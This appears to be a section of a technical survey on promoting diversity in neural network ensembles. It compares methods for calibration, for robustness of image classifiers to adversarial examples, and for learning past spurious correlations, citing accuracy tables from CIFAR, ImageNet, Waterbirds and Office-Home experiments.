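A large network can usually fit its training data with many different settings of its weights. In *How to Fill the Optimum Set?*, Gong, Wu and Liu (2022) use this freedom to seek "harmless diversity". They look for members that are as different as possible among the solutions that already minimise the training loss, so training accuracy takes priority over diversity.

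Each training step has two parts. The members first take an ordinary step down the gradient of their training loss, then move apart by at most a fixed fraction of that step's length. If the steps are small enough, a parabola bounds the loss from above, and the ordinary step ends at the parabola's lowest point. Any point closer to this lowest point than the starting point was has a smaller upper bound on its loss, so moving apart cannot undo all the progress of the ordinary step. One member's loss can still rise temporarily if the total falls. As the gradient approaches zero, so does the permitted move apart.

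This guarantee covers only the training loss. Two networks can fit the training data equally well and perform very differently on new examples, so the method could still harm test accuracy. The guarantee also assumes exact gradients, whereas neural network training normally estimates them from small batches.

Gong and colleagues trained three ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the diversity of their last-layer features. Ensemble accuracy was 92.0% both with their method and with no penalty, although their method lowered the average member's accuracy from 91.4% to 91.2%. A conventional penalty with a fixed weight of 0.1 reduced ensemble accuracy to 91.4%. A second version of their method, which limits only the highest loss among the members and so lets the other members' losses rise further, reduced it to 91.3%.

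The benefit was in calibration, with the average gap between the ensemble's confidence and its accuracy falling from 4.03 to 3.38 percentage points. The fixed penalty reduced the gap almost as much, to 3.39, so the new method mainly added protection against the loss of accuracy. The networks were also weaker than they could have been, since Rame and Cord's independent ensemble of four shallower ResNet-32 branches reached 94.75% on the same data set. It is unclear whether diversity would be as harmless for members that good.

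### Choosing how much members share

Suteu and Şerban accept the trade-off and let an engineer choose a point on it. Their 2026 method uses an implicit ensemble, in which one network acts as several members. The members share the network's main weights, but each has its own output layer and its own scale factors, which adjust the size of the network's internal signals in the normalisation layers. The method keeps each scale factor between 0 and 1, so the factor shows how heavily a member uses a feature.

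For each feature, a softmax function turns the members' scale factors into shares that sum to 1. The penalty pushes up the scale factors of members with more than an equal share and pushes down the rest. A temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. If four members have scale factors of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the first member's share is 48% at τ = 0.1, and the penalty pushes strongly towards giving it the feature. At τ = 1 its share is 27%, close to an equal split, and the push is over 100 times weaker. The penalty therefore assigns each feature to few members when the temperature is low but lets them all use it when the temperature is high.

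Varying the temperature on CIFAR-100 moved the ensemble steadily along a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The ordinary penalty weight mattered much less. Changing it by a factor of 1,000 altered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Differences between members' scale factors had a correlation of about 0.85 with the Jensen gap. In Gillis and colleagues' tests, by contrast, large differences in weights produced almost no difference in predictions.

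With four members, the implicit ensemble reached 84.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 using a large network, WideResNet-28-10, while a deep ensemble with four times as many parameters reached 83.0%. With ResNet-50, the implicit ensemble reached 80.8% and the deep ensemble 80.9%. In the ImageNet experiments, which started from a pretrained vision transformer, the deep ensemble was more accurate, at 83.7% against 82.3%. A single network scored 82.1% there, so the implicit ensemble gained little accuracy, but it was the best calibrated of the methods tested.

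These comparisons test the whole design, not the penalty alone. FiLM-Ensemble, the most similar method without a diversity penalty, scored 82.8% in the WideResNet test, but its scale factors and learning rates also differ, so it is unclear how much of the 1.6-point advantage came from the diversity penalty.

### Which gains would survive a fair comparison?

The DICE results show how easily other changes can be mistaken for the effect of a diversity penalty. Most of the improvement for separate networks came from the bottleneck, which an engineer could add to independent members. Tuning can also distort the comparison, because researchers usually choose a penalty's weight by the performance of the whole ensemble, while the independent baseline keeps settings chosen for a single network. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that tuning for the whole ensemble generally matched or improved its performance,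 although choosing weight decay this way mainly affected calibration. Better tuning might therefore not explain DICE's gains in accuracy, but researchers should still tune the baseline for ensemble performance.

Gains in calibration should also be measured against a stronger baseline. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, chosen on validation data to make its probabilities more or less confident. (Suteu and Şerban's temperature, which controls sharing, is unrelated.) Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend choosing one temperature for the whole ensemble, which requires no retraining. Gong and colleagues' improvement might shrink if the independent networks were also scaled this way.

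The most convincing accuracy gain comes from DICE, whose diversity term adds about half a percentage point when members share layers. That result is from small networks and small images. For large networks trained separately, there is no comparably clean evidence that any of these methods improves accuracy. Abe and colleagues' negative result does not rule out an improvement, because it covers only penalties on predictions.

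There is no similar study of penalties on features and weights in large, separately trained networks, with several runs at each penalty strength. The independent ensembles used for comparison would need the same bottleneck or other regularisation, settings tuned for the ensemble's loss, and an equal computing budget, which might be enough to train an extra member.

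## Does gradient separation make an ensemble harder to attack?

A gradient penalty might be worth some lost accuracy if it protected the ensemble from attack. Trinh and colleagues found that the penalty barely changed accuracy on blurred and noisy images, but blur and noise are ordinary damage, whereas an attacker looks for the small change to each image that most hurts the prediction.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the ensemble's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples for it, and relies on them to transfer to the ensemble. The attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel by at most ε, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A common choice of ε for small colour photographs is 0.03, or about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

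### Why attacks transfer between members with aligned gradients

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change to each pixel within ε.

If an attacker moves an image a short distance ε along the gradient of member 1's loss, ∇J₁, member 2's loss changes by about ε|∇J₂|c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two members' gradients. At c = 0.9, member 2's loss rises 90% as fast as it would if the attacker followed ∇J₂ instead. At c = 0 it hardly changes at first, and when c is negative it falls.

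Kariyappa and Qureshi built their gradient alignment loss (GAL) on this reasoning. An ensemble is only as safe as its most similar members, so they wanted to penalise the largest cosine between any two. A maximum is awkward to train on because it depends on one pair at a time, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation:

GAL = ln (sum over pairs of exp(c))

The training loss is the mean member loss plus λ × GAL, with λ = 0.5 in their experiments. GAL only loosely approximates the maximum cosine over pairs, because a cosine can't exceed 1. It weights a pair at c = 0.9 only about 2.5 times as heavily as a pair at c = 0, so in practice the penalty works more like an average over pairs than a maximum.

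They tested it with black-box attacks on ensembles of five networks. The table shows their results for ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack, in per cent, is for the most successful of five attacks. Ensemble adversarial training, an existing defence, expands the training data with adversarial examples made for a fixed, previously trained model.

| Training | Clean images | Attack, ε = 0.03 | Attack, ε = 0.09 |
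|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 88.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| GAL | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 71.3 | 46.3 |

GAL raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 8.6% to 50.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images by almost five points. Some of the gain may come from training on noisy images, since Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the GAL ensembles partly on noisy copies and don't mention doing so for the independent ensembles. The existing defence did better than GAL in all three columns, although adding GAL to it further improved accuracy under attack. Kariyappa and Qureshi ran no white-box attacks on the ensembles.

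### How much protection orthogonal gradients can give

An attacker who knows the members does not have to choose one of them to attack. Let g₁ and g₂ be two members' loss gradients, both of length 1 and orthogonal to each other. A step of total length ε halfway between them is

δ = ε(g₁ + g₂)/√2

and its effect on each member is

δ·g₁ = δ·g₂ = ε/√2 ≈ 0.71ε

One step therefore moves both members 71% as far as it could move either alone. The same construction moves each of M members with orthogonal gradients by ε/√M. To do as much damage to every member as to a single network, the attacker needs a change √M times as large, which is 2.2 times for five members and 10 times for 100.

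If every pair of gradients has the same cosine c, the effect on each of the M members is ε√((1 + (M − 1)c)/M). The expression under the root can't be negative, so c can't go below −1/(M − 1). This limit is −1 (opposite gradients) for two members and −0.25 for five.

Even the factor of √M depends on limiting the total length of the change. Most of these experiments limit the change to each pixel instead, which can remove the protection altogether. If one member uses only the left half of an image and another uses only the right half, their gradients are orthogonal, but the attacker can still change every pixel in both halves by the full ε. Each member's output then changes as much as it would if that member were attacked alone.

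The calculation also assumes gradients of equal length. If one member's gradient has length 10 and the other's has length 1, making them orthogonal reduces the length of their average from 5.5 to 5.0. With two gradients of length 5.5, it would fall from 5.5 to 3.9. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*, criticise GAL for ignoring length, and add a second penalty intended to balance it. It has the same form as the penalty in negative correlation learning, with gradient lengths in place of predictions, divided by the square of the average length g. It therefore equals

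−(|∇Jᵢ| − g)²/g²

Minimising it pushes the lengths apart, which is the opposite of balancing them.

### When the gradients point in opposite directions

For two members, GAL is lowest when the cosine between their gradients is −1. This seems to protect the ensemble perfectly, because a small attack that makes one member less confident of the correct label makes the other more confident. *TRS* (2021) objects that the members also respond in opposite ways to small, harmless changes, when both should respond alike.

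Opposed gradients can also hide errors from an attacker without removing them. Let x be the size of a change to an image, and let a positive score mean that a member classifies the image correctly. Suppose the two members' scores are

s₁ = 1 + x − 3x² and s₂ = 1 − x − 3x²

At x = 0 both members are correct, and their slopes are 1 and −1, so the cosine is −1. The average score is 1 − 3x², which has zero slope at x = 0, so an attacker who follows its gradient from there does not move. At x = 1 the scores are −1 and −3, so both members are wrong, and both are also wrong at x = −1. An attacker who starts at x = 0.1 finds a slope of −0.6 and soon reaches inputs that both members get wrong. This effect, called gradient masking, makes a defence look strong against attacks that rely on the gradient at the original image, so careful evaluations repeat each attack from several random starting points.

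### Adding smoothness

The example works because the slopes change quickly as x moves away from zero. If they didn't change, the gradients at the original image would describe the members' behaviour everywhere. *TRS*, short for Transferability Reduced Smooth, therefore combines orthogonal gradients with smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved.

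The penalty for each pair of members is

λ₁|c| + λ₂ × max (|∇J₁| + |∇J₂|)

The absolute value makes a cosine of 0 the goal, which removes the incentive to make the gradients point in opposite directions. The second term indirectly encourages smoothness. For each training image, the program searches nearby images for the one where the two members' gradients have the greatest total length, and training then shortens the gradients there.

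A theorem supports the combination. It limits the probability that two members both classify an image correctly but that one attack makes both choose the attacker's target label:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ − εK(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²]

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the members' average losses on clean images, K is the maximum length of their gradients, and S is the largest cosine between their gradients on any input. ℓ is the smallest loss either member gives the target label. The square root is the same factor that equals 0.71 for orthogonal gradients. The theorem applies only when the denominator is positive.

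With average losses of 0.05, ℓ = 4, εK = 1.5 and βε² = 0.5, the limit on transfer is 20% for parallel gradients and 11% for orthogonal ones. If the members are less smooth, so that βε² is 1.4, the limit for orthogonal gradients exceeds 100% and does not restrict transfer. This formalises the claim that orthogonality needs smoothness. The limit is a weak guarantee for a real network because ℓ is a minimum over all inputs, so one confident mistake in favour of the target label brings it close to zero. Training also controls the cosine only at the training images, while S covers every input.

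The experiments are more informative. This table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack for GAL, *TRS*, and two partial versions of *TRS*. One partial version uses only the absolute cosine. The other also shortens the gradients, but only at the training images.

| Attack | GAL | Absolute cosine only | Cosine and gradient length at training images | *TRS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
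| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 19.2 | 56.1 | 35.8 | 44.2 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 50.5 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 15.1 |

The cosine-only ensemble resisted the one-step attack better than full *TRS* did, but it failed on every image against a repeated attack half the size. The most direct evidence available on gradient separation alone is therefore negative. The comparison with GAL also suggests that opposed gradients were not the main problem, since switching to the absolute cosine did not help until the smoothness term was added.

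Smoothness may account for most of the gain in robustness. A separate comparison in *TRS* found that it contributed slightly more than the cosine term, though both mattered. The smoothness term also involves searching for the worst nearby image at every training step, which closely resembles adversarial training, the standard way to defend a single network. At ε = 0.02, accuracy under attack is 15.1%, so attacks still succeed on most images.

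*TRS* reports a negligible loss of clean accuracy, and a clear advantage against large black-box attacks, with over 25% accuracy at ε = 0.06 when every other ensemble it tested was below 6%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, got more mixed results when they trained ensembles of three larger networks with *TRS*'s default settings:

| Network and data set | Clean, ordinary | Clean, *TRS* | Black-box attack, ordinary | Black-box attack, *TRS* |
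|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 94.4 | 30.3 | 30.8 |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 73.3 | 15.2 | 12.3 |
| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 77.1 | 72.6 | 16.5 | 23.2 |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on CIFAR-10 but by about four on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-18, the defence gave no real protection on either data set. Tuning might have helped, but a defence that needs tuning for each network is harder to rely on.

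### What happened when attackers tried harder

The best-known failure of an ensemble defence was that of adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a penalty on predictions that Rame and Cord compared with DICE. ADP rewards members for disagreeing about the classes they consider less likely. If three members are all 90% sure that an image shows a cat, one might give most of the remaining probability to "dog", another to "frog" and the third to "truck". An attack that changes the first member's answer to "dog" might then fail to do the same to the others.

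Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced ADP in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* and reported no loss of accuracy on clean images. For five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.8% with ADP and 93.6% without. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, accuracy was 44.2% with ADP and 37.4% without.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. The original tests had used ten steps of ε/10 each, so an attack could reach the limit only if every step went the same way. At ε = 0.02, ADP also appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8%), which they thought unlikely. They took the strongest released ensemble and improved the attack in stages, keeping ε at 0.01:

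| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| As first reported | 48.4 |
| Steps three times as long | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7 |
| A second type of attack added | 5 |
| Second attack repeated | 0 |

The second type of attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The attackers mostly ran existing methods for longer and did not need to find a new weakness in ADP.

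The original figures for ordinary ensembles also suggested that the attack was too weak to show whether a defence works. Pang and colleagues' attack left an undefended ensemble 37.4% accurate. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked an ordinary ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks at the same ε, using 50 steps and five random starts, and reduced its accuracy to 1.8%.

ADP never compares the members' gradients, so its failure does not show that gradient separation fails. The evidence against gradient penalties comes from the direct tests, in which GAL and the cosine-only version of *TRS* scored below 1% under PGD at ε = 0.02. As with ADP, weak attacks had made both methods look much more robust.

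GAL held up better against black-box attacks. Yang and colleagues tested each ensemble on 30 adversarial versions of each image, and counted an image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. At ε = 0.03, ordinary ensembles and ADP both scored 0%, while a five-member GAL ensemble scored 33.3%. That score fell to 9.2% when the attacker also used GAL to train the substitute models. So separating gradients gives some protection, provided that the attacker knows little about the target.

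### Training members on each other's adversarial examples

GAL compares gradients as a stand-in for what matters, which is whether an attack on one member fools another. DVERGE trains on that directly. Yang and colleagues start from the idea that networks trained on the same data learn many of the same "non-robust" features, patterns that help to predict the label but that small changes can alter. They first train the members in the ordinary way and then repeat these steps:

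1. Pick two training images, such as a cat and a truck.
2. Change the truck slightly, within a limit, until a chosen layer of member 1 responds to it almost as it responds to the cat.
3. Train the other members to label the altered picture "truck".
4. Do the same for each of the other members in turn.

The altered picture still looks like a truck, but member 1 tends to classify it as a cat, so it is an adversarial example for member 1. The first version of the objective rewarded members for a high loss on the label "cat" for such pictures. Because that reward has no upper limit, training could have diverged, so Yang and colleagues changed the objective to reward predicting the correct label instead.

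In three-member ensembles attacked at ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one DVERGE member also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% for ADP and above 80% between two of the three GAL members. In the white-box tests in *TRS*, DVERGE's accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 was 37.1%, compared with 8.3% for GAL and 50.5% for the paper's own method.

An ensemble can be easier to attack even when attacks transfer less often between its members. In Yang and colleagues' tests of DVERGE, attacks transferred less often when the method matched responses only at the output layer than when it used an early layer. But accuracy under black-box attack was also lower, at 37.3% compared with 50.7%, because using the early layer made each member harder to attack. Some of DVERGE's protection therefore comes from stronger members rather than from the differences between them.

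Going from three members to eight raised DVERGE's black-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 51.0% to 65.0%, but lowered GAL's from 39.8% to 21.7%. Against white-box attacks at the same ε, the eight-member DVERGE ensemble scored only 10.7%. This is roughly what one would expect from a defence that forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation but leaves every member with weaknesses.

### Do smoother members share more weaknesses?

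Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that smoothness and diversity can conflict, although *TRS* treats them as complementary. They limited how much each layer of a network could magnify a change in its input. Tightening the limit made each ResNet-18 harder to fool, but it also made an attack that fooled one member more likely to fool another.

They suggest that the limit leaves networks less room to differ, so their decision boundaries become more alike. They also prove that if two members' losses change by at most L per unit of distance, then

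difference in loss on the attacked image ≤ 2Lε + difference in loss on the original

A small L therefore forces the two losses to be similar. But both could be low, in which case the attack has failed on both, so the inequality doesn't prove that transfer increases. Selection may also explain part of the measured increase, because the transfer rate counts only attacks that succeed against the first member. As members become more robust, the remaining successes may come mostly from images that are hard for every member to classify.

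The result is compatible with the theorem in *TRS*, where attack transfer depends more closely on the cosine similarity between members' gradients when the members are smooth. Smooth members should therefore share few attacks if their gradients are orthogonal and many if their gradients are similar. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) accordingly calls smoothness a "double-edged sword" for ensembles.

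For the ensemble as a whole, the benefit was larger than the harm. With three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, limiting the layers raised accuracy under black-box attack from 30.3% to 35.2%. To separate the members' layers, LOTOS then finds the input direction that a layer in one member magnifies most, and penalises the corresponding layer in another member for responding strongly to it. Adding this penalty raised accuracy only slightly further, to 36.3%.

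Separation mattered more in a test with larger ensembles. Going from three members to nine raised accuracy under black-box attack from 16.4% to 17.0% for ordinary networks, from 26.4% to 27.5% for networks with limited layers, and from 32.2% to 45.1% with LOTOS. Adding members that share weaknesses evidently helps little. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used white-box attacks only to measure transfer between members, so these gains may not hold against an attacker who knows the ensemble.

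### Adversarial training for a similar cost

Adversarial training makes new adversarial examples for the current model at every step and trains the model to classify them correctly. It is expensive, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. Yang and colleagues measured it alongside the diversity methods, using three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and the same graphics card. Accuracies are in per cent:

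| Training | Hours | Clean | Black-box, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0 | 93.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| ADP | 2.0 | 92.8 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| GAL | 7.5 | 88.3 | 39.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 10.5 | 91.3 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 11.5 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 |

DVERGE and adversarial training need nearly the same amount of computation, so the choice between them depends on the expected attacks. Against a white-box attacker at ε = 0.03, only adversarial training offers much protection. DVERGE is 14 percentage points more accurate on clean images, and it gives more correct answers if less than about 39% of the inputs are black-box attacks at ε = 0.03, or less than about 23% are white-box attacks of the same size. These thresholds are based on average accuracy, so they are of little use where one successful attack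 would be a disaster.

GAL is hard to recommend based on these figures. Training it took about two thirds as long as adversarial training, and it was less accurate than DVERGE on clean images and gave no protection against the stronger white-box attack.

Diversity may be more useful as an addition to adversarial training. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4% with three members and from 79.4% to 85.0% with eight. Black-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 also rose by about two points, but white-box accuracy at the same ε fell from 48.2% to 44.1% with three members and from 48.9% to 40.8% with eight. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capacity, since a small network that learns more non-robust features has less room for robust ones.

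## What unlabelled data and starting model do disagreement methods need?

A conflict rate near 1 suits D-BAT, which rewards opposite answers, and a rate near ½ usually suits DivDis, which rewards independent ones. Benoit and colleagues proved this for a simple case and measured how much the conflict rate matters on images. They found that the choice of starting network also matters a great deal.

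### Two rules in a square

In the simple case, the inputs are points in a square. The intended rule labels a point 1 if it lies in the right half, and the spurious rule labels it 1 if it lies in the lower half. Training points come only from the upper left quarter, where both rules give 0, and the lower right quarter, where both give 1. In the other two quarters the rules conflict. Every candidate model separates the two labels with a straight line through the centre, and the first model has already learned the spurious rule, so its line is horizontal.

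Suppose first that all the unlabelled points lie in the two conflicting quarters, so the conflict rate is 1. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the second model contradicts the first on all of them. Both the intended rule and the spurious rule with its answers reversed do this, but only the intended rule fits the training labels. DivDis's penalty is lowest when the second model contradicts the first on half of the points. The only boundary that does this and fits the training labels is the diagonal, which is 45 degrees away from the intended rule and mislabels half of the unlabelled points.

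If the unlabelled points are spread evenly over the whole square, the intended rule contradicts the spurious one on exactly half of them (a conflict rate of ½), so DivDis finds the intended rule. D-BAT's second model can contradict the first everywhere only by reversing the spurious rule, which gets every training point wrong. D-BAT's penalty is infinite when two fully certain models agree, so in this idealised case it outweighs the training labels even when its weight λ is tiny.

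For a conflict rate q between ½ and 1, Benoit and colleagues derive the angle between the second DivDis boundary and the horizontal:

angle = 90° − arctan((2q − 1)/q)

The intended rule is at 90 degrees. The same geometry gives the share of conflicting points that the second model mislabels, (2q − 1)/(2q):

| Conflict rate | Angle of the DivDis boundary | Conflicting points mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
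| 1 | 45° | 50% |
| 0.75 | 56° | 33% |
| 0.6 | 72° | 17% |
| 0.5 | 90° | 0% |

DivDis therefore degrades gradually. In theory, D-BAT degrades abruptly, because any unlabelled points from the two quarters where the rules agree are enough to make the reversed spurious rule optimal. But real classifiers are never fully certain, and in experiments D-BAT's boundary also turned gradually, from the intended rule at a conflict rate of 1 to the reversed spurious rule at 0.5. With small neural networks instead of straight boundaries, D-BAT misclassified training points at conflict rates of both 0.75 and 0.5.

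The formula applies to a sequential version of DivDis, which Benoit and colleagues created so that both methods would start from the same first model. They tested the original DivDis, which trains its heads together, only by experiment. It recovered both rules at a conflict rate of ½ but missed the intended rule at a conflict rate of 1.

### How large the effect is on images

The image tests used collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph of a car or truck. Digit and vehicle matched on every training image, and the test images paired them at random. As in the square, D-BAT was most accurate at a conflict rate of 1 and DivDis at ½, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. Below ½, the accuracy of both methods fell towards chance. At a conflict rate of 0, the unlabelled collages pair digits and vehicles exactly as the training set does, so they contain no information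 about which one matters. Choosing the best λ separately for each conflict rate did not change the pattern.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA, the collection of photographs of faces. Here the label was hair colour, the spurious feature was gender, and the two were completely correlated in training. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

| Conflict rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
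| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

Each method again did best at its predicted rate, but moving from one rate to the other lowered accuracy by less than two points. Sequential DivDis matched D-BAT at D-BAT's best rate. The 30-point drops may therefore be due in large part to the collages, where a small network has to choose between two unrelated pictures. Average accuracy could also hide larger drops in rare groups, such as blond men. On both data sets, having some conflicting images was clearly better than having none.

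### The starting network

Engineers usually train an image classifier starting from a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, rather than from random weights. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods from ten starting points with different architectures and pretraining. On Office-Home, they trained on clip art and product pictures and tested on photographs. They also used the version of Waterbirds with complete spurious correlation.

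The table gives results for six of the ten. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MoCo, MAE and DINO are methods for pretraining a network without labels. "Ordinary" is the first D-BAT model, trained without a penalty, and the D-BAT column shows the second model. The DivDis results are for the better of two heads. Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracy and Office-Home figures are average accuracy, both in per cent.

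| Starting network | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
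| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

Using the second-best starting network instead of the best lowered performance by between 10 and 21 points, depending on the method and data set. No network was best on both data sets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which network to use, because the MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after further training but did much worse than the best network in all four comparisons.

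On Office-Home, disagreement explains little of this sensitivity. The ordinary models' accuracy already ranged from 5% to 76% across the ten starting points, and D-BAT changed most of them by only a few points. Waterbirds is the better test because the penalty's effect there ranged from large to almost none, depending on the network. D-BAT raised worst-group accuracy from 11.9% to 55.5% with the MAE network, but added only half a point with the MoCo network, whose ordinary model was already better. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet labels improved by 24 points with D-BAT and lost 10 points with DivDis.

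Training more members gives an ensemble more chances to find the intended rule, but it did little to make up for a poor starting network in Benoit and colleagues' experiments. They tried up to five members with the second-best network for each method and data set, and the best member's accuracy barely changed. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's second model scored 57.1%, while its third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%. DivDis got worse when they increased the number of heads to 64, perhaps because averaging the penalty over some 2,000 pairs makes it hard to optimise. Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty, by contrast, generally did better with more models on the four-picture collages, but those contained four features to find instead of two.

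### Why many different rules can all be useless

Disagreement alone does not guarantee that any member is good. Take four unlabelled inputs whose correct labels are all 0, and seven members that label them as follows:

0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111

Any two of these members agree on at most two of the four inputs, so they are as diverse as either penalty requires. But six of them are right on exactly half of the inputs, and the seventh is always wrong. Benoit and colleagues extend this to larger sets of inputs with a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes. When the number of inputs N is a power of two, 2N − 1 members can all differ from one another on at least half of the inputs without any of them beating chance.

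The proof shows only that such sets exist, not that training produces them. To see what training produces, the researchers measured an agreement score. They labelled the images according to one member's rule, trained two new networks on some of them from different random seeds, and counted how often the two agreed on the rest. A high score means that the rule suits this kind of network, which learns it consistently.

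On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the rules found by D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, close to the intended rule's 0.83 and far above the 0.63 for random labels, so the penalties did not produce arbitrary labellings. But the members were only 60% and 57% accurate, because the network readily learns many rules that have nothing to do with the task.

Pretraining changes which rules a network learns easily. On Waterbirds, DivDis found rules with high agreement scores from both random and pretrained weights, but worst-group accuracy was 28.9% with random weights and 81.3% with pretrained ones. So whether the intended rule is among the simplest that fit the data, as Pagliardini and colleagues assume, seems to depend on the network as well as the task.

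### When new unlabelled data reverse the ranking of two networks

The starting network also affects the conflict rate, because it influences which spurious rule the first model learns. Benoit and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has only fully connected layers. The intended task was to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They also used two artificial labellings of the same images, one especially easy for MLPs to learn and one especially easy for ResNets. They trained only on images where all three labellings agreed, so each network's first model would tend to learn the artificial labelling that was easy for its architecture.

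They then ran D-BAT on two different sets of unlabelled images, with the same training data. The table shows per cent accuracy on held-out images of the same kind as the unlabelled ones. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| How often the intended label conflicts with each favourite | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Always with the MLP's, half the time with the ResNet's | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| Half the time with the MLP's, always with the ResNet's | 55.4 | 77.0 |

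Each network did well when its first model was wrong on every unlabelled image, which is the condition D-BAT needs. It scored little better than chance when the conflict rate for the feature it learned first was ½. The MLP was the better network on the first set but the worse one on the second, so a comparison on the first set alone would have led to the wrong choice for the second.

The researchers designed the labellings to produce this reversal and tested only D-BAT, so the experiment does not show how often it would happen with natural data or whether it happens with other methods. It does show that the relevant conflict rate depends on what the model has learned as well as on the data. For example, a set of images of cows on beaches has a conflict rate of 1 for a model that learned to detect grass, and possibly 0 for one that learned to detect horns.

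### ACE: disagreeing only where it comes easily

D-BAT and DivDis each have one ideal conflict rate. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimum rate instead. Its method assumes that the two rules conflict on at least a chosen share of the unlabelled inputs, and it lets the members agree on the rest. Two of the six authors work at Aligned AI, which partly funded the research, and the paper describes the method as patent pending.

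ACE trains two heads on a two-class task. Each step handles the labelled batch in the ordinary way and the unlabelled batch as follows:

1. For every unlabelled input, multiply the probability that head A gives to class 0 by the probability that head B gives to class 1. Do the same with the classes swapped.
2. Select the k inputs with the highest product in each direction. These are the ones on which the heads are already most inclined to disagree.
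3. Train the heads to give those opposite answers more confidently.
4. Apply no penalty to the other inputs.

The assumed minimum sets k, the number of unlabelled inputs selected in each direction. With 64 unlabelled inputs, k is 3 for a minimum of 0.1 and 16 for a minimum of 0.5. The minimum starts at zero and rises during training, so training begins with the heads' clearest disagreements.

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled inputs and the intended and spurious rules conflict on 30 of them, 15 in each direction. With a minimum of 0.1, ACE selects five in each direction, and two heads that have learned the two rules perfectly incur no penalty. With a minimum of 0.5, it must select 25 in each direction. Both rules give the same label on ten of each 25, so the penalty pushes at least one head away from its rule.

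Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible penalty whenever the assumed minimum is no higher than the true rate. For D-BAT this holds only at a conflict rate of 1. For DivDis it holds only at the rate that independent rules would produce. If the two rules assign class 1 to shares a and b of the unlabelled inputs, that rate is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

This equals ½ when each class makes up half of the inputs, but only 0.18 when each rule assigns class 1 to a tenth of them. So DivDis's ideal rate also depends on how common the classes are.

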